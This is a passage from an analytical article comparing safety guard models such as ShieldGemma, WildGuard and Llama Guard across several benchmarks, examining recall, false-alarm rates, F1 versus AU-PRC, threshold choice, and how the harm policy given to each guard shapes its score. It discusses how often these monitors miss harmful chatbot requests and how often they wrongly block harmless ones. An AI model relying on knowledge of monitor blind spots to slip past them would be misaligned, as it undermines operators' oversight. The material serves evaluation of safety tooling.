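| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.455 | 0.12 | 0.822 | 0.586 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.333 | 0.11 | 0.785 | 0.468 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 0.249 | 0.07 | 0.807 | 0.380 |

ShieldGemma missed more than half of the harmful items, but the items it flagged were usually harmful by the test's labels, and its precision was the highest of all 14 models. It ranked 11th by recall, 10th by F1 and 8th by accuracy. WildGuard's F1 was 15 points higher, while Llama Guard 4 scored lower than ShieldGemma on recall, precision and F1.

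Most of ShieldGemma's misses fall in a few categories. The table shows recall by kind of harm.

| Kind of harm | ShieldGemma 2B | WildGuard | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.960 | 0.960 | 0.815 |
| Violence | 0.697 | 0.969 | 0.807 |
| Hate speech | 0.650 | 0.811 | 0.328 |
| Sexual content | 0.643 | 0.729 | 0.297 |
| Health misinformation | 0.548 | 0.778 | 0.574 |
| Threats | 0.343 | 0.577 | 0.205 |
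| Harassment | 0.165 | 0.704 | 0.186 |
| Profanity | 0.144 | 0.560 | 0.121 |

ShieldGemma matches WildGuard on suicide and self-harm, but that category has only 173 items. ShieldGemma's low score on profanity is probably because Harsh and colleagues didn't prompt it to check for obscenity. They list four categories for ShieldGemma, the same number as on Google's model card, and obscenity isn't one of them.

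That explanation doesn't work for harassment, which is one of the four. Either ShieldGemma really misses five out of six cases of harassment, or the test counts items as harassment that don't fit Google's definition. The second is plausible because of where those items came from.

### A test set made mostly of web text

Harsh and colleagues combined four sources of very different sizes.

| Source | Harmful items | Harmless items | ShieldGemma recall | WildGuard recall |
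|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | 31,583 | 35,938 | 0.379 | 0.666 |
| BeaverTails | 11,553 | 0 | 0.653 | 0.931 |
| StrongREJECT (forbidden requests) | 154 | 0 | 0.890 | 1.000 |
| HarmBench | 103 | 0 | 0.816 | 1.000 |

RealToxicityPrompts supplies 73% of the harmful items and all of the harmless ones. Its prompts are the openings of sentences from web pages, which few people would type into a chatbot. Its labels come from Perspective API, so most of this test measures how often each guard agrees with another automatic classifier. Harsh and colleagues acknowledge that taking all the harmless items from one source could bias the results.

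They count a web text as harmful if its toxicity score is above 0.5. Their counts at other cut-offs show that 37,513 of the 67,521 web texts, or 56%, score between 0.4 and 0.6. For most of the texts, then, a small change in the automatic score would reverse the label.

The label may also depend on text the guards never saw. Each score is the average for a sentence opening and its continuation, but Harsh and colleagues say they tested only prompts. If the guards read just the opening, a guard that passed a mild opening could be marked wrong because the continuation was vicious. BeaverTails has a similar problem because its human annotators judged each question together with a chatbot's answer. A harmless question with a harmful answer would count as harmful even if the guard read only the question.

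Another problem is that 55% of the items are harmful, so a guard that flagged every item would get an F1 of 0.71, higher than eight of the 14 models, including ShieldGemma. It would also rank first because its recall would be perfect. PoliteGuard, a small model that Intel trained to detect impoliteness, flagged 59% of the harmful items and 54% of the harmless ones, which is barely better than guessing, but it still ranked ninth, two places above ShieldGemma.

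Qwen3Guard's first place also depends on a scoring choice, as the model would have ranked tenth by recall if Harsh and colleagues had counted its "controversial" verdict as safe.

The F1 ranking changes considerably with the toxicity cut-off. At a cut-off of 0.7, only 24% of the items count as harmful, and ShieldGemma has the third-best F1 (0.545), behind Granite Guardian (0.553) and DynaGuard (0.550), a model that accepts custom policies. WildGuard scores 0.531 and Qwen3Guard 0.494. Harsh and colleagues describe the rankings as stable across cut-offs, but their figures support this only for the top three by recall. The higher cut-off isn't a fairer test, because it counts moderately toxic text as harmless and so penalises guards that flag it.

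The paper also gives conflicting false-alarm figures for ShieldGemma. Its tables imply that the model wrongly flagged 5.4% of all items, while a chart of the same results shows 11.7%. The chart is probably wrong, because the tables are consistent with one another. Still, the discrepancy is large enough to affect any judgment of how cautious the model is.

WildGuard's lead over ShieldGemma holds up against most of these objections. Calculations from the published figures show that WildGuard caught about 77% of the web texts that scored above 0.7, where the label is least doubtful, and ShieldGemma caught about 54%. On BeaverTails, where people assigned the labels, WildGuard leads by 28 points. But BeaverTails contributes no harmless items here, so a guard that flags more readily scores higher on it without being penalized for false alarms, and WildGuard's false-alarm rate on the web texts was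 almost three times ShieldGemma's.

Giving each source equal weight doesn't close the gap either. The testing firm Artificial Analysis used this method in *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison run in partnership with NVIDIA, to keep its largest dataset from dominating the average. On the four sources that Harsh and colleagues used, equal weighting gives an average recall of 0.90 for WildGuard and 0.68 for both ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4. ShieldGemma moves up from 11th to ninth.

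Harsh and colleagues used only ShieldGemma's "Yes" or "No" answers in the Domyn test, not the probabilities behind them, so their results can't show whether the model ranks examples poorly by risk or only has a high threshold. Its 82% precision and 46% recall suggest that the threshold is too high, but the data don't show how many extra false alarms a lower one would cause.

### Opposite errors in a newer test

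TRACE, which Wu and colleagues published in August 2026, uses no web text. The researchers work at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia and at the oil company Aramco. Their funding includes a gift from Google, so bias against Google's models is unlikely to explain a low rank.

They collected 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese. The harmful prompts come from S-Eval, which covers nine risk categories and includes many disguised requests, and the harmless ones come from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Four language models then wrote reasoning and replies, producing 5,000 complete examples. Three other language models labelled each part by majority vote, and people reviewed only the cases where no model in the majority could quote a passage to support its label.

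| F1 | Prompts | Reasoning | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard 8B | 0.912 | 0.826 | 0.842 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.884 | 0.757 | 0.836 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 0.870 | 0.796 | 0.814 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.864 | 0.596 | 0.699 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.731 | 0.631 | 0.660 |
| Llama Guard 2 8B | 0.705 | 0.637 | 0.634 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.665 | 0.507 | 0.629 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.605 | 0.590 | 0.579 |
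| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.494 | 0.539 | 0.504 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.484 | 0.529 | 0.510 |
| Llama Guard 1 7B | 0.399 | 0.243 | 0.347 |

ShieldGemma 9B ranks 15th of 18 on prompts, and the 2B model ranks 16th. WildGuard beats the 9B model by 26 points on prompts and 12 on replies, but the two score almost the same on reasoning. Both ShieldGemma models score lower than a guard that flags everything, which would score at least 0.70 on prompts and about 0.62 on replies.

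How ShieldGemma compares with Llama Guard depends on the Llama Guard version. ShieldGemma 9B beats the first Llama Guard by 21 points on prompts, which agrees with Google's claim and contradicts GuardBench. It trails Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 8B on all three tasks. Llama Guard 4 beats both ShieldGemma models here on prompts and replies, though it did worse than ShieldGemma 2B in the Domyn test.

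Some other models' rankings vary even more between tests. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard ranked 13th of 14 in the Domyn test, with a recall of 25%, but sixth of 18 on prompts in TRACE. Any single ranking is therefore weak evidence about a model, including ShieldGemma.

TRACE may also favour some of the models at the top. Alibaba trained Octopus, one of the 18 guards, on S-Eval data. Several researchers who built S-Eval also worked on YuFeng-XGuard, which has the best scores on reasoning and replies. This overlap doesn't affect the comparison between ShieldGemma and WildGuard.

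The most puzzling disagreement is over which errors ShieldGemma makes. Harsh and colleagues found that it misses harmful text and rarely raises false alarms. But Wu and colleagues found that its false-alarm rate is much higher than its miss rate on prompts, reasoning and replies, and they conclude that both sizes of the model block large amounts of safe content. The mismatch between harm policies can't explain this disagreement. S-Eval includes hacking, privacy and bad professional advice, which Google's definitions don't cover, so a guard that followed those definitions would miss more harmful text on TRACE but wouldn't block more harmless messages.

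The 2B model's results on prompts are hard to reconcile with a working classifier. About 53% of the prompts that Wu and colleagues scored are harmful, judging by the precision and recall they report for PolyGuard. With that share, an F1 of 0.494 ties the model's recall $r$ to its false-alarm rate $f$:

$$r \approx 0.33 + 0.29f$$

If the false-alarm rate $f$ is higher than the miss rate, $1 - r$, then $f$ must be above 0.52 and $r$ must be lower than $f$, which means ShieldGemma 2B flagged harmless prompts more often than harmful ones. In the Domyn test, the same model flagged 12% of harmless items and 46% of harmful ones. It may do far worse on real chatbot messages than on web text, but an error in how Wu and colleagues ran the model or read its answers would produce the same pattern. The 9B model's scores on prompts don't imply that it flagged harmless prompts more often than harmful ones,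 so its place near the bottom is more credible than the 2B model's.

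## The view that the best guard model depends on its use

Artificial Analysis writes that "there is no single best guardrail" and advises operators to choose by asking which error would harm their product more. On a social platform or in a creative tool, a few missed harmful messages are tolerable, and wrongly blocked messages frustrate legitimate users. In a clinical tool or a child-safety system, one miss can be unacceptable, so the operator accepts more false alarms. Speed also limits the choice, because an accurate guard may be too slow for a live chat.

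On this view, Google's ranking and the later ones could all be correct. Each is based on a score that combines misses and false alarms, and the order depends on how much weight each type of error gets.

### How the class mix changes the order

Two invented guards show the effect. Guard A catches 60% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Guard B catches 85% and wrongly flags 20%. The table shows their results on 10,000 messages when half are harmful and when 7% are. About 7% of messages are harmful in the version of ToxicChat's test set that Artificial Analysis used. Rao and colleagues used a smaller selection in which 13% are harmful.

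| | A, half harmful | B, half harmful | A, 7% harmful | B, 7% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages caught | 3,000 of 5,000 | 4,250 of 5,000 | 420 of 700 | 595 of 700 |
| False alarms | 250 | 1,000 | 465 | 1,860 |
| Precision | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| F1 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.38 |

B leads by 10 points of F1 on the first set but trails by 15 on the second. The difference comes from B's lower precision on the second set, where three out of four of its flags are wrong.

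The ranking changes when about 24% of prompts are harmful. Most public prompt sets have a higher share than that, so averaging over many of them tends to favour guards like B. ToxicChat, one of the two outside sets in Google's comparison, is the main exception.

The figures from Harsh and colleagues show a similar reversal with real models. They recalculated F1 at several toxicity cut-offs for the five models with the highest recall. At the lowest cut-off, 90.6% of the items count as harmful, and the order from best to worst is Qwen3Guard, Nemotron Safety Guard, WildGuard, MD-Judge and Granite Guardian. At the highest, 24.5% count as harmful and the order is reversed. The change in the share of harmful items is only part of the reason, since the cut-off also changes which items count as harmful.

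### Putting a price on the two errors

An operator who can estimate the cost of each error doesn't need F1. Hu, in *Safety-Flag*, gives the average cost of a guard's errors per message as

$$R = (1 - \pi) \cdot FA + \pi \cdot \lambda \cdot Miss$$

Here π is the share of messages that are harmful, FA is the false-alarm rate, Miss is the miss rate, and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. For example, suppose 7% of messages are harmful in both a creative writing tool and a clinical tool. The creative writing tool's operator thinks a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, and the clinical tool's operator thinks it is ten times as bad.

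| | Writing tool (λ = 2) | Clinical tool (λ = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Guard A | 0.93 × 0.05 + 0.07 × 2 × 0.40 = 0.103 | 0.93 × 0.05 + 0.07 × 10 × 0.40 = 0.327 |
| Guard B | 0.93 × 0.20 + 0.07 × 2 × 0.15 = 0.207 | 0.93 × 0.20 + 0.07 × 10 × 0.15 = 0.291 |
| No guard | 0.07 × 2 = 0.140 | 0.07 × 10 = 0.700 |

A is the better choice for the writing tool, where B is worse than having no guard, and B is the better choice for the clinical tool. B becomes the better choice when a miss is about eight times as bad as a false alarm. If only 1% of messages are harmful, that threshold rises to about 59 times.

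With the error rates from Harsh and colleagues, ShieldGemma's rank in the same calculation depends heavily on λ. When 7% of messages are harmful and λ is 5, ShieldGemma 2B has the lowest expected loss of their 14 models, at 0.30. WildGuard's is 0.40, which is worse than the 0.35 for running no guard. When λ is 20, Nemotron Safety Guard has the lowest loss, at 0.61, and ShieldGemma is eighth, at 0.87.

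These costs assume that false-alarm rates measured on web text also hold for an operator's own traffic, which Harsh and colleagues didn't test.

### What each measure rewards

Few testers state a cost for each error, but every measure they use implies one.

Ranking by recall alone, as Harsh and colleagues do, ignores false alarms. *Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guards on a benchmark covering eight fields. On legal content, Llama Guard 2 had the highest recall, 0.866, but only the sixth-best F1, 0.622. These figures imply a precision of about 0.49, so roughly half of its flags were false alarms. Kang and colleagues report recall, the false-alarm rate and F1 together.

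Which model comes first in the Domyn test also depends on how much false alarms matter. Harsh and colleagues counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" verdict as unsafe, arguing that the 37-point gain in recall outweighs the extra false alarms. Their figures imply that this raises the false-alarm rate from 7% to 46%. On their test set, where 55% of items are harmful, the trade is worthwhile even if a miss is slightly less bad than a false alarm. With 7% harmful, a miss would have to be at least 14 times as bad as a false alarm.

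F1 also implies a cost ratio, one that changes with the score. One more correct flag raises F1 as long as it brings fewer than

$$\frac{2}{F_1} - 1$$

extra false alarms. At an F1 of 0.83 the limit is 1.4 false alarms for each extra catch, and at 0.38 it is 4.3. F1 therefore tolerates more false alarms from a weak guard than from a strong one, for reasons unrelated to any product.

Guards with similar F1 scores can also make quite different errors. *Exstill* (2026) reports that Polyglot-DC2-Guard and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard have F1 scores within a point of each other on harmful content. But Polyglot-DC2-Guard flags 9.8% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, less than half Qwen3Guard's rate. These figures come from Polyglot-DC2-Guard's developer.

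Other testers weight F1 differently. *CourtGuard* (2026) reports F2, a version of F1 that gives recall more weight. On the 7% set, guards A and B tie on F2 at 0.57. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) uses weighted F1, on the grounds that harmless queries are more common in real use. Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores for harmful and harmless items, weighted by the number of each. On the same set, A scores 0.93 and B scores 0.85, but a guard that never flags anything scores 0.90. Weighted F1 is thus a poor guide when harmful messages are rare.

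Two F1 scores may not be comparable even when they use the same formula. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), the developers' paper on another guard model, reports an F1 of 0.756 for harmful replies with one test program and 0.671 with another, and notes that the programs include different items.

AU-PRC, Google's headline measure, depends only on the order of the scores. A guard that scored every harmful message 0.3 and every harmless one 0.1 would have a perfect AU-PRC, but with a threshold of 0.5 it would miss every harmful message. GuardBench criticizes AU-PRC because it can hide weak recall, and this is one way that can happen.

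Defenders of AU-PRC value it because it doesn't depend on a threshold. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of a guard adapted to one local language setting, gives this reason for using AU-PRC to compare the guard with its base model. It uses the false-alarm rate to measure everyday usefulness, because false alarms in the developers' deployment annoyed users and raised maintenance costs. AU-PRC is the better measure for an operator who will tune the threshold, while error rates at the default threshold are better for one who will use the guard as shipped.

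Kang and colleagues avoid AU-PRC because testers can't calculate it for commercial filters such as Microsoft's Azure Content Safety and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, which don't give out scores. The researchers also doubt that a language model's token probabilities are calibrated estimates of harm. This objection is weaker, because AU-PRC depends only on how the scores rank the examples.

Besides AU-PRC, IBM's *Granite Guardian* (2024) reports measures more relevant to operators, namely F1 at a threshold of 0.5 and recall at false-alarm rates of 10%, 1% and 0.1%. Recall at the lower rates matters when harmful messages are rare. If 1% of messages are harmful and a guard catches 60% of them, its false-alarm rate must be below about 0.6% for most of its flags to be right.

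### Thresholds chosen on the test data

Guards A and B could be the same model with a high threshold for A and a low one for B. A tester who reports optimal F1 would then use B's threshold on the half-harmful set and A's on the other, for an average F1 of 0.68. An operator who kept A's threshold for both sets would average 0.63, or 0.60 with B's.

Guard A gains the extra five points only because its cutoff was chosen using the test's correct answers. A rival model that gave only yes-or-no verdicts, and made exactly the same errors as guard A did before that adjustment, would appear five points worse. Google's 4.3-point lead over WildGuard comes from a comparison of this kind.

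A small test set adds to the problem, since the best threshold then partly reflects which few messages happened to be in it.

Newer work continues the practice. *Exstill* reports "best mode" scores, calculating F1 once with "controversial" verdicts counted as unsafe and once with them counted as safe, then keeping the higher score for each benchmark. An operator would have to choose one reading for all traffic.

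A fairer method is to set the threshold on separate data. *Gate AI* (2026), a vendor's paper about its own filter, splits 12,111 items from 16 public datasets into five parts and chooses the threshold on parts held out for that purpose. The vendor picks a threshold that keeps false alarms at or below 1% overall and applies it to every dataset. The paper also reports results at the threshold that maximises F1.

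Testers can also derive scores from yes-or-no guards, so that they can be compared on equal terms with guards that supply scores. *TWGuard* used the probability of the first word of the guard's answer as the score. Hu showed that this method also works for WildGuard, so Google's comparison didn't have to treat WildGuard as a model without a threshold.

### Guards that are worse on both errors

If one guard misses more harmful messages than another and also raises more false alarms on the same items, the formula ranks it lower for every class mix and every weight given to a miss. An operator then has no reason to prefer it, unless it is faster, cheaper to run, or covers a kind of harm that the other guard handles badly. Hu's test has one such pair, in which NVIDIA's Aegis guard did worse than WildGuard on both errors.

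Six of the 14 models in the Domyn test are worse than some other model on both recall and false-alarm rate. WildGuard is narrowly one of them, with a recall of 0.738 and a false-alarm rate of 0.33 against Nemotron Safety Guard's 0.773 and 0.31. ShieldGemma 2B isn't among the six, but only because of how Harsh and colleagues treated Qwen3Guard's "controversial" verdicts. When these count as safe, Qwen3Guard catches 46.8% of harmful items with a false-alarm rate of 7%, while ShieldGemma catches 45.5% with 12%. With λ at 5 and 7% of messages harmful, Qwen3Guard's weighted error is then 0.25, below ShieldGemma's 0.30. On this data, even an operator who mainly wants few false alarms would then do better with Qwen3Guard than with ShieldGemma.

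In results from Kang and colleagues, one model is better on both kinds of error for some content, while for other content each model is better on one. On content about human resources at service companies, WildGuard's recall was 0.723 and ShieldGemma 9B's was 0.239. The published F1 and recall imply that ShieldGemma also raised about twice as many false alarms. On social media messages, WildGuard again had much higher recall, 0.851 against 0.296, but it raised about 1.7 times as many false alarms as ShieldGemma. The better model for social media messages therefore depends on how much each kind of error matters, while WildGuard is better for the human resources content either way.

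A guard model that does worse at one threshold may do better at another. To show that one guard is better overall, a tester needs to measure the false-positive and false-negative rates of both on the same items, across all the thresholds an operator might use.

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tests a guard at six thresholds, with false alarm rates from 0.1% to 10% on WildChat conversations, and measures its recall on 105 harmful requests that a chatbot had answered. The original guard caught none of them at the strictest threshold and 68% at the loosest. One retrained version caught 47% at the strictest and 98% at the loosest, and another caught 60% and 97%. Both beat the original at all six thresholds.

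Neither retrained version beat the other at every setting. One had higher recall at the two strictest settings, the other at three of the looser ones, and they tied at the fifth. Some of these gaps are a single point, or about one request out of 105. On this evidence, retraining improved the guard for any operator, but the choice between the two new versions depends on how many false alarms the operator can accept.

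## Which harm policy and settings each test gave the models

A tester can run WildGuard or Llama Guard as shipped, but ShieldGemma needs a written rule in its input. The tester has to choose the rules, decide whether to ask about them separately or together, and decide how to combine the answers. A low ShieldGemma score may be due to the model or to those choices, and few testers publish enough detail to tell which.

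### One question or several

Suppose an operator asks ShieldGemma 9B four questions about one message and gets these scores.

| Question | Score |
|---|---|
| Does it violate the rule on dangerous content? | 0.03 |
| Does it violate the rule on harassment? | 0.81 |
| Does it violate the rule on hate speech? | 0.10 |
| Does it violate the rule on sexual content? | 0.22 |

Google takes the highest of the four scores, 0.81, so the guard flags the message at a threshold of 0.5. A tester who asked only the first question would get 0.03, and one who averaged the four scores would get 0.29, so both would let the message through. Google and both testers would report their results as ShieldGemma's.

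Asking more questions also causes more false alarms. If each question wrongly flagged 3% of harmless messages, and the errors were independent, four questions would flag 11% of them and six would flag 17%. Real errors overlap, so the true increase is smaller. Still, a guard tested with one question will tend to miss a lot of harmful messages and rarely raise a false alarm, and the same guard will tend to be stricter when tested with six.

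The paper *ShieldGemma* describes how Google trained the model on one harm definition at a time, so a question that lists ten harms is unlike anything in that training. Combining harms in one question would save runs, because each question is a separate run of the model.

Mozilla.ai's software library takes a single policy text when a developer sets up the guard, according to its page *ShieldGemma*. The F1 of 0.769 that Mozilla.ai measured on OpenAI Moderation therefore applies to ShieldGemma with one particular policy. Google asked a separate question for each of OpenAI's categories, chose the best threshold afterwards, and got F1 scores between 0.805 and 0.821 on the same dataset.

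In the Domyn test, Harsh and colleagues counted a "Yes" from ShieldGemma as unsafe, but they don't say whether they asked about its four categories separately or how they combined the answers. For DuoGuard, a small guard model that scores 12 categories, they say they flagged an item if any score exceeded 0.5. ShieldGemma's recall was 0.165 on harassment and 0.960 on self-harm. Leaving out the harassment question could explain the low harassment figure, but so could mislabelled web text.

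### Poly-Guard's eight fields

ShieldGemma's lowest published scores come from Poly-Guard, which Kang and colleagues built from more than 150 policy documents in eight fields: social media, human resources, finance, law, education, code generation, cybersecurity and general regulation (the EU's AI Act and its data protection law, the GDPR). The finance rules come from bodies such as the US Treasury, and the human resources rules from the policies of ten companies, including Google.

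GPT-4o condensed the documents into more than 1,000 short rules in over 400 categories. Language models with weak safety training then wrote texts that break each rule, some openly and some subtly. Next, Kang and colleagues had a model rewrite each text into a harmless one with as few changes as possible, keeping the sensitive subject but changing the purpose to something like education, defence or satire. A guard that reacts to alarming words will therefore flag both versions. The full set has more than 100,000 texts, about half of them harmful.

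Poly-Guard's labels depend on the rewriting. It counts a satirical version of a racist post as harmless, but Google's definition of hate speech has no exception for satire, so ShieldGemma could follow its instructions exactly and still be marked as raising a false alarm. Poly-Guard's rules also go well beyond what most guards look for. The code section, for example, counts a program as harmful if it contains any of 35 known kinds of security flaw.

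Kang and colleagues ran 19 guards. The table gives F1 for four of them and for OpenAI's older moderation service.

| F1 | ShieldGemma 2B | ShieldGemma 9B | Llama Guard 4 | WildGuard | OpenAI, older service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media: messaging | 0.048 | 0.387 | 0.621 | 0.760 | 0.116 |
| Social media: communities | 0.055 | 0.362 | 0.659 | 0.743 | 0.101 |
| Social media: streaming | 0.045 | 0.432 | 0.647 | 0.760 | 0.114 |
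| EU AI Act | 0 | 0.117 | 0.053 | 0.566 | 0 |
| GDPR | 0 | 0.072 | 0.060 | 0.664 | 0 |
| Human resources: service firms | 0.088 | 0.305 | 0.363 | 0.770 | 0.034 |
| Human resources: consumer firms | 0.044 | 0.205 | 0.399 | 0.717 | 0.013 |
| Finance | 0 | 0.019 | 0.585 | 0.865 | 0 |
| Law | 0 | 0.028 | 0.566 | 0.764 | 0 |
| Education | 0.022 | 0.182 | 0.335 | 0.694 | 0.033 |
| Code | 0.165 | 0.253 | 0.390 | 0.550 | 0 |
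| Cybersecurity | 0.268 | 0.513 | 0.835 | 0.802 | 0.008 |

A guard that flagged everything would score about 0.67 in each row. WildGuard scores higher than that in nine of the twelve rows, and ShieldGemma 9B in none. Averaged over the twelve rows, ShieldGemma 9B ranks 14th of the 19 guards and ShieldGemma 2B ranks 16th, both behind every version of Llama Guard. IBM's 3-billion-parameter Granite Guardian scores highest on finance (0.904), law (0.802), education (0.800) and the AI Act (0.679).

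Kang, Chen and colleagues presented the benchmark in *PolyGuard* (2025) at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The title drops the hyphen, so it can be confused with the guard model PolyGuard, a separate project that had the best prompt score in TRACE. Two of the nine researchers work at Virtue AI, a company that sells guard models and helped fund the work. None of the 19 guards is Virtue AI's, but the company has a commercial interest in showing that existing guards leave gaps.

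### What explains the zeros

A zero on finance could mean that Google's definitions don't cover financial crime, that the tester gave the model the wrong instructions, or that the model ranked the texts sensibly but scored them all below the threshold.

Kang and colleagues say in their appendix that they kept each guard's default configuration and followed the vendor's instructions or the guard's tutorial on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. They used only the guards' yes-or-no verdicts. They don't say which rules they gave ShieldGemma, how many questions they asked about each text, or how they combined the answers. They had written a rule for every harmful text, and ShieldGemma accepts such rules as input, but the default settings would not include them.

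Gaps in policy coverage explain much of the 9B model's result on finance. The finance rules cover acts such as evading money-laundering controls, forging documents and manipulating markets, none of which appears in Google's six definitions. OpenAI's older service and Microsoft's Azure filter also scored zero on finance. WildGuard, which has a category for fraud and illegal activities, scored 0.865.

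In the social media tests, ShieldGemma 9B also did well on the subjects Google trained it for and badly on others. On hate speech under Instagram's rules, its F1 was 0.859, ahead of WildGuard (0.847), Llama Guard 3 8B (0.777) and Llama Guard 4 (0.734). Under YouTube's rules, its score ranged from zero in one category to 0.915 in another, where the best of the 19 guards got 0.923.

Llama Guard's scores rose as Meta lengthened the model's list of categories. Its average F1 under Instagram's rules rose from 0.294 for the first version to 0.605 for the fourth, and on misinformation from 0.045 to 0.692. Meta also changed the underlying model each time, so the longer list is only part of the cause.

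Coverage explains the 9B model's score of 0.019 on finance. The score is fair for a bank that installs ShieldGemma with Google's definitions, because the model would let nearly every market-manipulation request through. It is of little use to an operator willing to write a rule about market manipulation, because Kang and colleagues did not report trying one.

The 2B model had an F1 of 0.078 and a recall of 0.041 on Instagram hate speech, which Google's definitions plainly cover. But in the Domyn test, the same model caught 65% of hate speech. Google and GuardBench both found that the two sizes scored almost the same on prompts.

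Its scores on cybersecurity and code are stranger still. In a test set that is half harmful, a guard with recall $r$ and false-alarm rate $f$ has

$$\frac{F_1}{r} = \frac{2}{1 + r + f}$$

Since neither $r$ nor $f$ can exceed 1, this ratio is at least two thirds, and it equals two thirds only when the guard flags everything. The same limit holds for averages over several such sets. If the averages have a ratio of two thirds, everything the guard caught must come from sets in which it flagged everything.

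Kang and colleagues report that the 2B model had an F1 of 0.268 and a recall of 0.400 on Poly-Guard's cybersecurity texts, a ratio of F1 to recall of 0.67. On code, its F1 was 0.165 and its recall 0.249, a ratio of 0.66. The cybersecurity texts fall into five parts, and a model that flagged every text in two parts and none in the other three would average nearly the same scores, with an F1 of 0.267 and a recall of 0.400.

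So in these two fields the 2B model seems to have given the same answer to every text in a part, harmful or harmless. Missing coverage would not cause this, and a badly placed threshold would do so only if the scores within each part hardly varied. The most likely cause is a fault in the prompt or in how the testers read the answers. Kang and colleagues left ShieldGemma out of their comparison of model sizes because of its "consistently poor performance", but they offer no explanation for it.

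Two other guards also behave oddly in Poly-Guard:

- Llama Guard 3 1B has a recall between 0.44 and 0.54 in every field, and about half of its flags are wrong, which is what a coin toss would achieve on this data. On GuardBench its F1 was 0.780 on English prompts. Kang and colleagues cite its higher average, 0.485 against 0.423 for the 8B version, as evidence that smaller guards can beat larger ones.
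- MD-Judge 1 scores below 0.1 everywhere except cybersecurity, though MD-Judge v0.1, apparently the same model, reached 0.861 on GuardBench's prompts. Its row of scores for Discord also repeats its row for Reddit number by number, including the Reddit average, which looks like a copying error.

Because the results for at least three of the 19 guards are in doubt, the zeros for ShieldGemma 2B are poor evidence about the model. The 9B model's results are more believable, since they follow the subjects in Google's definitions. Kang and colleagues published verdicts without the underlying probabilities, so it is unknown whether a lower threshold would have raised the 9B model's recall. Low recall was common in their test. On social media, the guards averaged a precision of 0.701 and a recall of 0.479.

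### A policy that the tester wrote

Artificial Analysis did publish the instructions it used, which makes its June 2026 comparison the easiest to check. It ran each guard on 7,232 prompts, made up of 5,083 from ToxicChat, 1,699 from WildGuardTest and 450 from XSTest, and averaged the three F1 scores. The guards fell into four groups by how much of the instruction Artificial Analysis had to supply:

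- Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard 3 and 4, OpenAI's current moderation service and two generations of NVIDIA's Nemotron guards ran with their own built-in format.
- WildGuard and two other NVIDIA guards ran with the template that their developers publish.
- ShieldGemma 9B, Granite Guardian and gpt-oss-safeguard, which expect the operator to supply a policy, ran with policies that Artificial Analysis wrote.
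- Two general-purpose OpenAI models ran with a short instruction to act as a classifier.

Artificial Analysis wrote one broad guideline for ShieldGemma, "No Dangerous Content", and used it for all three datasets. It forbids content that helps someone harm themselves or others, and lists weapons, terrorism, crime, cyber abuse, fraud, privacy abuse, encouragement of self-harm, hate and harassment. It permits harmless educational, defensive or fictional discussion, which should help the model on the innocent but alarming-sounding questions in XSTest.

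Artificial Analysis says that this guideline covers more than ShieldGemma's four advertised categories and so makes the task "broader, not easier". It is broader in most respects, but it omits one of the four, sexual content, so ShieldGemma probably caught less than it would have with that category included. WildGuardTest is based on WildGuard's taxonomy, which has a category for sexual content, and Google used its own definition of sexual content when it tested ShieldGemma on ToxicChat.

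The name "dangerous content" may matter too, because the model learned it in a narrower sense. In Google's training data, it meant things like firearms, explosives, terrorism and instructions for suicide, while hate speech and harassment were defined separately. The new guideline puts all of these, plus fraud and privacy, under that one label, and the model gives a single yes or no. Artificial Analysis says it ran each model the way its developer documents, but Google's own method is to ask a separate question for each harm.

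OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard got a more detailed policy, which defines what counts as a request, a depiction and a harmless mention, lists nine kinds of violation and gives six worked examples. ShieldGemma and Granite Guardian got two sentences each. NVIDIA was the partner in the comparison, and its guards ran on the categories it had chosen for them. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) describes how one of these guards can also take a policy from the operator, but Artificial Analysis did not test it that way. A guard has an advantage when it runs on its maker's categories rather than on someone else's summary, though there is no sign that anyone meant to disadvantage ShieldGemma, and Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently.

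Artificial Analysis published the scores as interactive charts, without a table, and its article doesn't discuss ShieldGemma's results. Any ShieldGemma score in the charts is for the 9B model with that one guideline. A second run with Google's four published definitions and the maximum rule would show how much of the result comes from the wording.

ShieldGemma may not be able to follow every rule an operator writes. A guard trained on a few fixed definitions can learn which kinds of text usually get a "Yes" and rely little on the wording of the rule. Meta tried to prevent this in Llama Guard by deleting categories from some of its training examples. Google's account of ShieldGemma's training includes no such step. The best evidence that ShieldGemma adapts to new rules is Google's own test on OpenAI Moderation, which used OpenAI's definitions, but most of those cover the same harms as Google's.

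Even models built to apply written policies often make mistakes. On OpenAI's internal test of accuracy across several policies, the 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard scored 43.6%. The general-purpose model of the same size scored 32.1%, so the special training helped.

OpenAI also scored gpt-oss-safeguard on the OpenAI Moderation data, using its own internal safety policies, one of which it adapted to reflect later changes. Harsh and colleagues wrote a separate policy for each of their harm categories and measured a recall of 25%. The two tests gave the model different instructions and different data, so the results can differ without either being wrong. Models that read a policy from the prompt don't necessarily rank low. In the Domyn test, Granite Guardian and DynaGuard, which both accept custom policies, came fifth and sixth of 14.

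### Turning answers into verdicts

The tester has to convert each guard's answer into "safe" or "unsafe". This is easy with most guards but not all, and the conversion can move a model a long way up or down a ranking.

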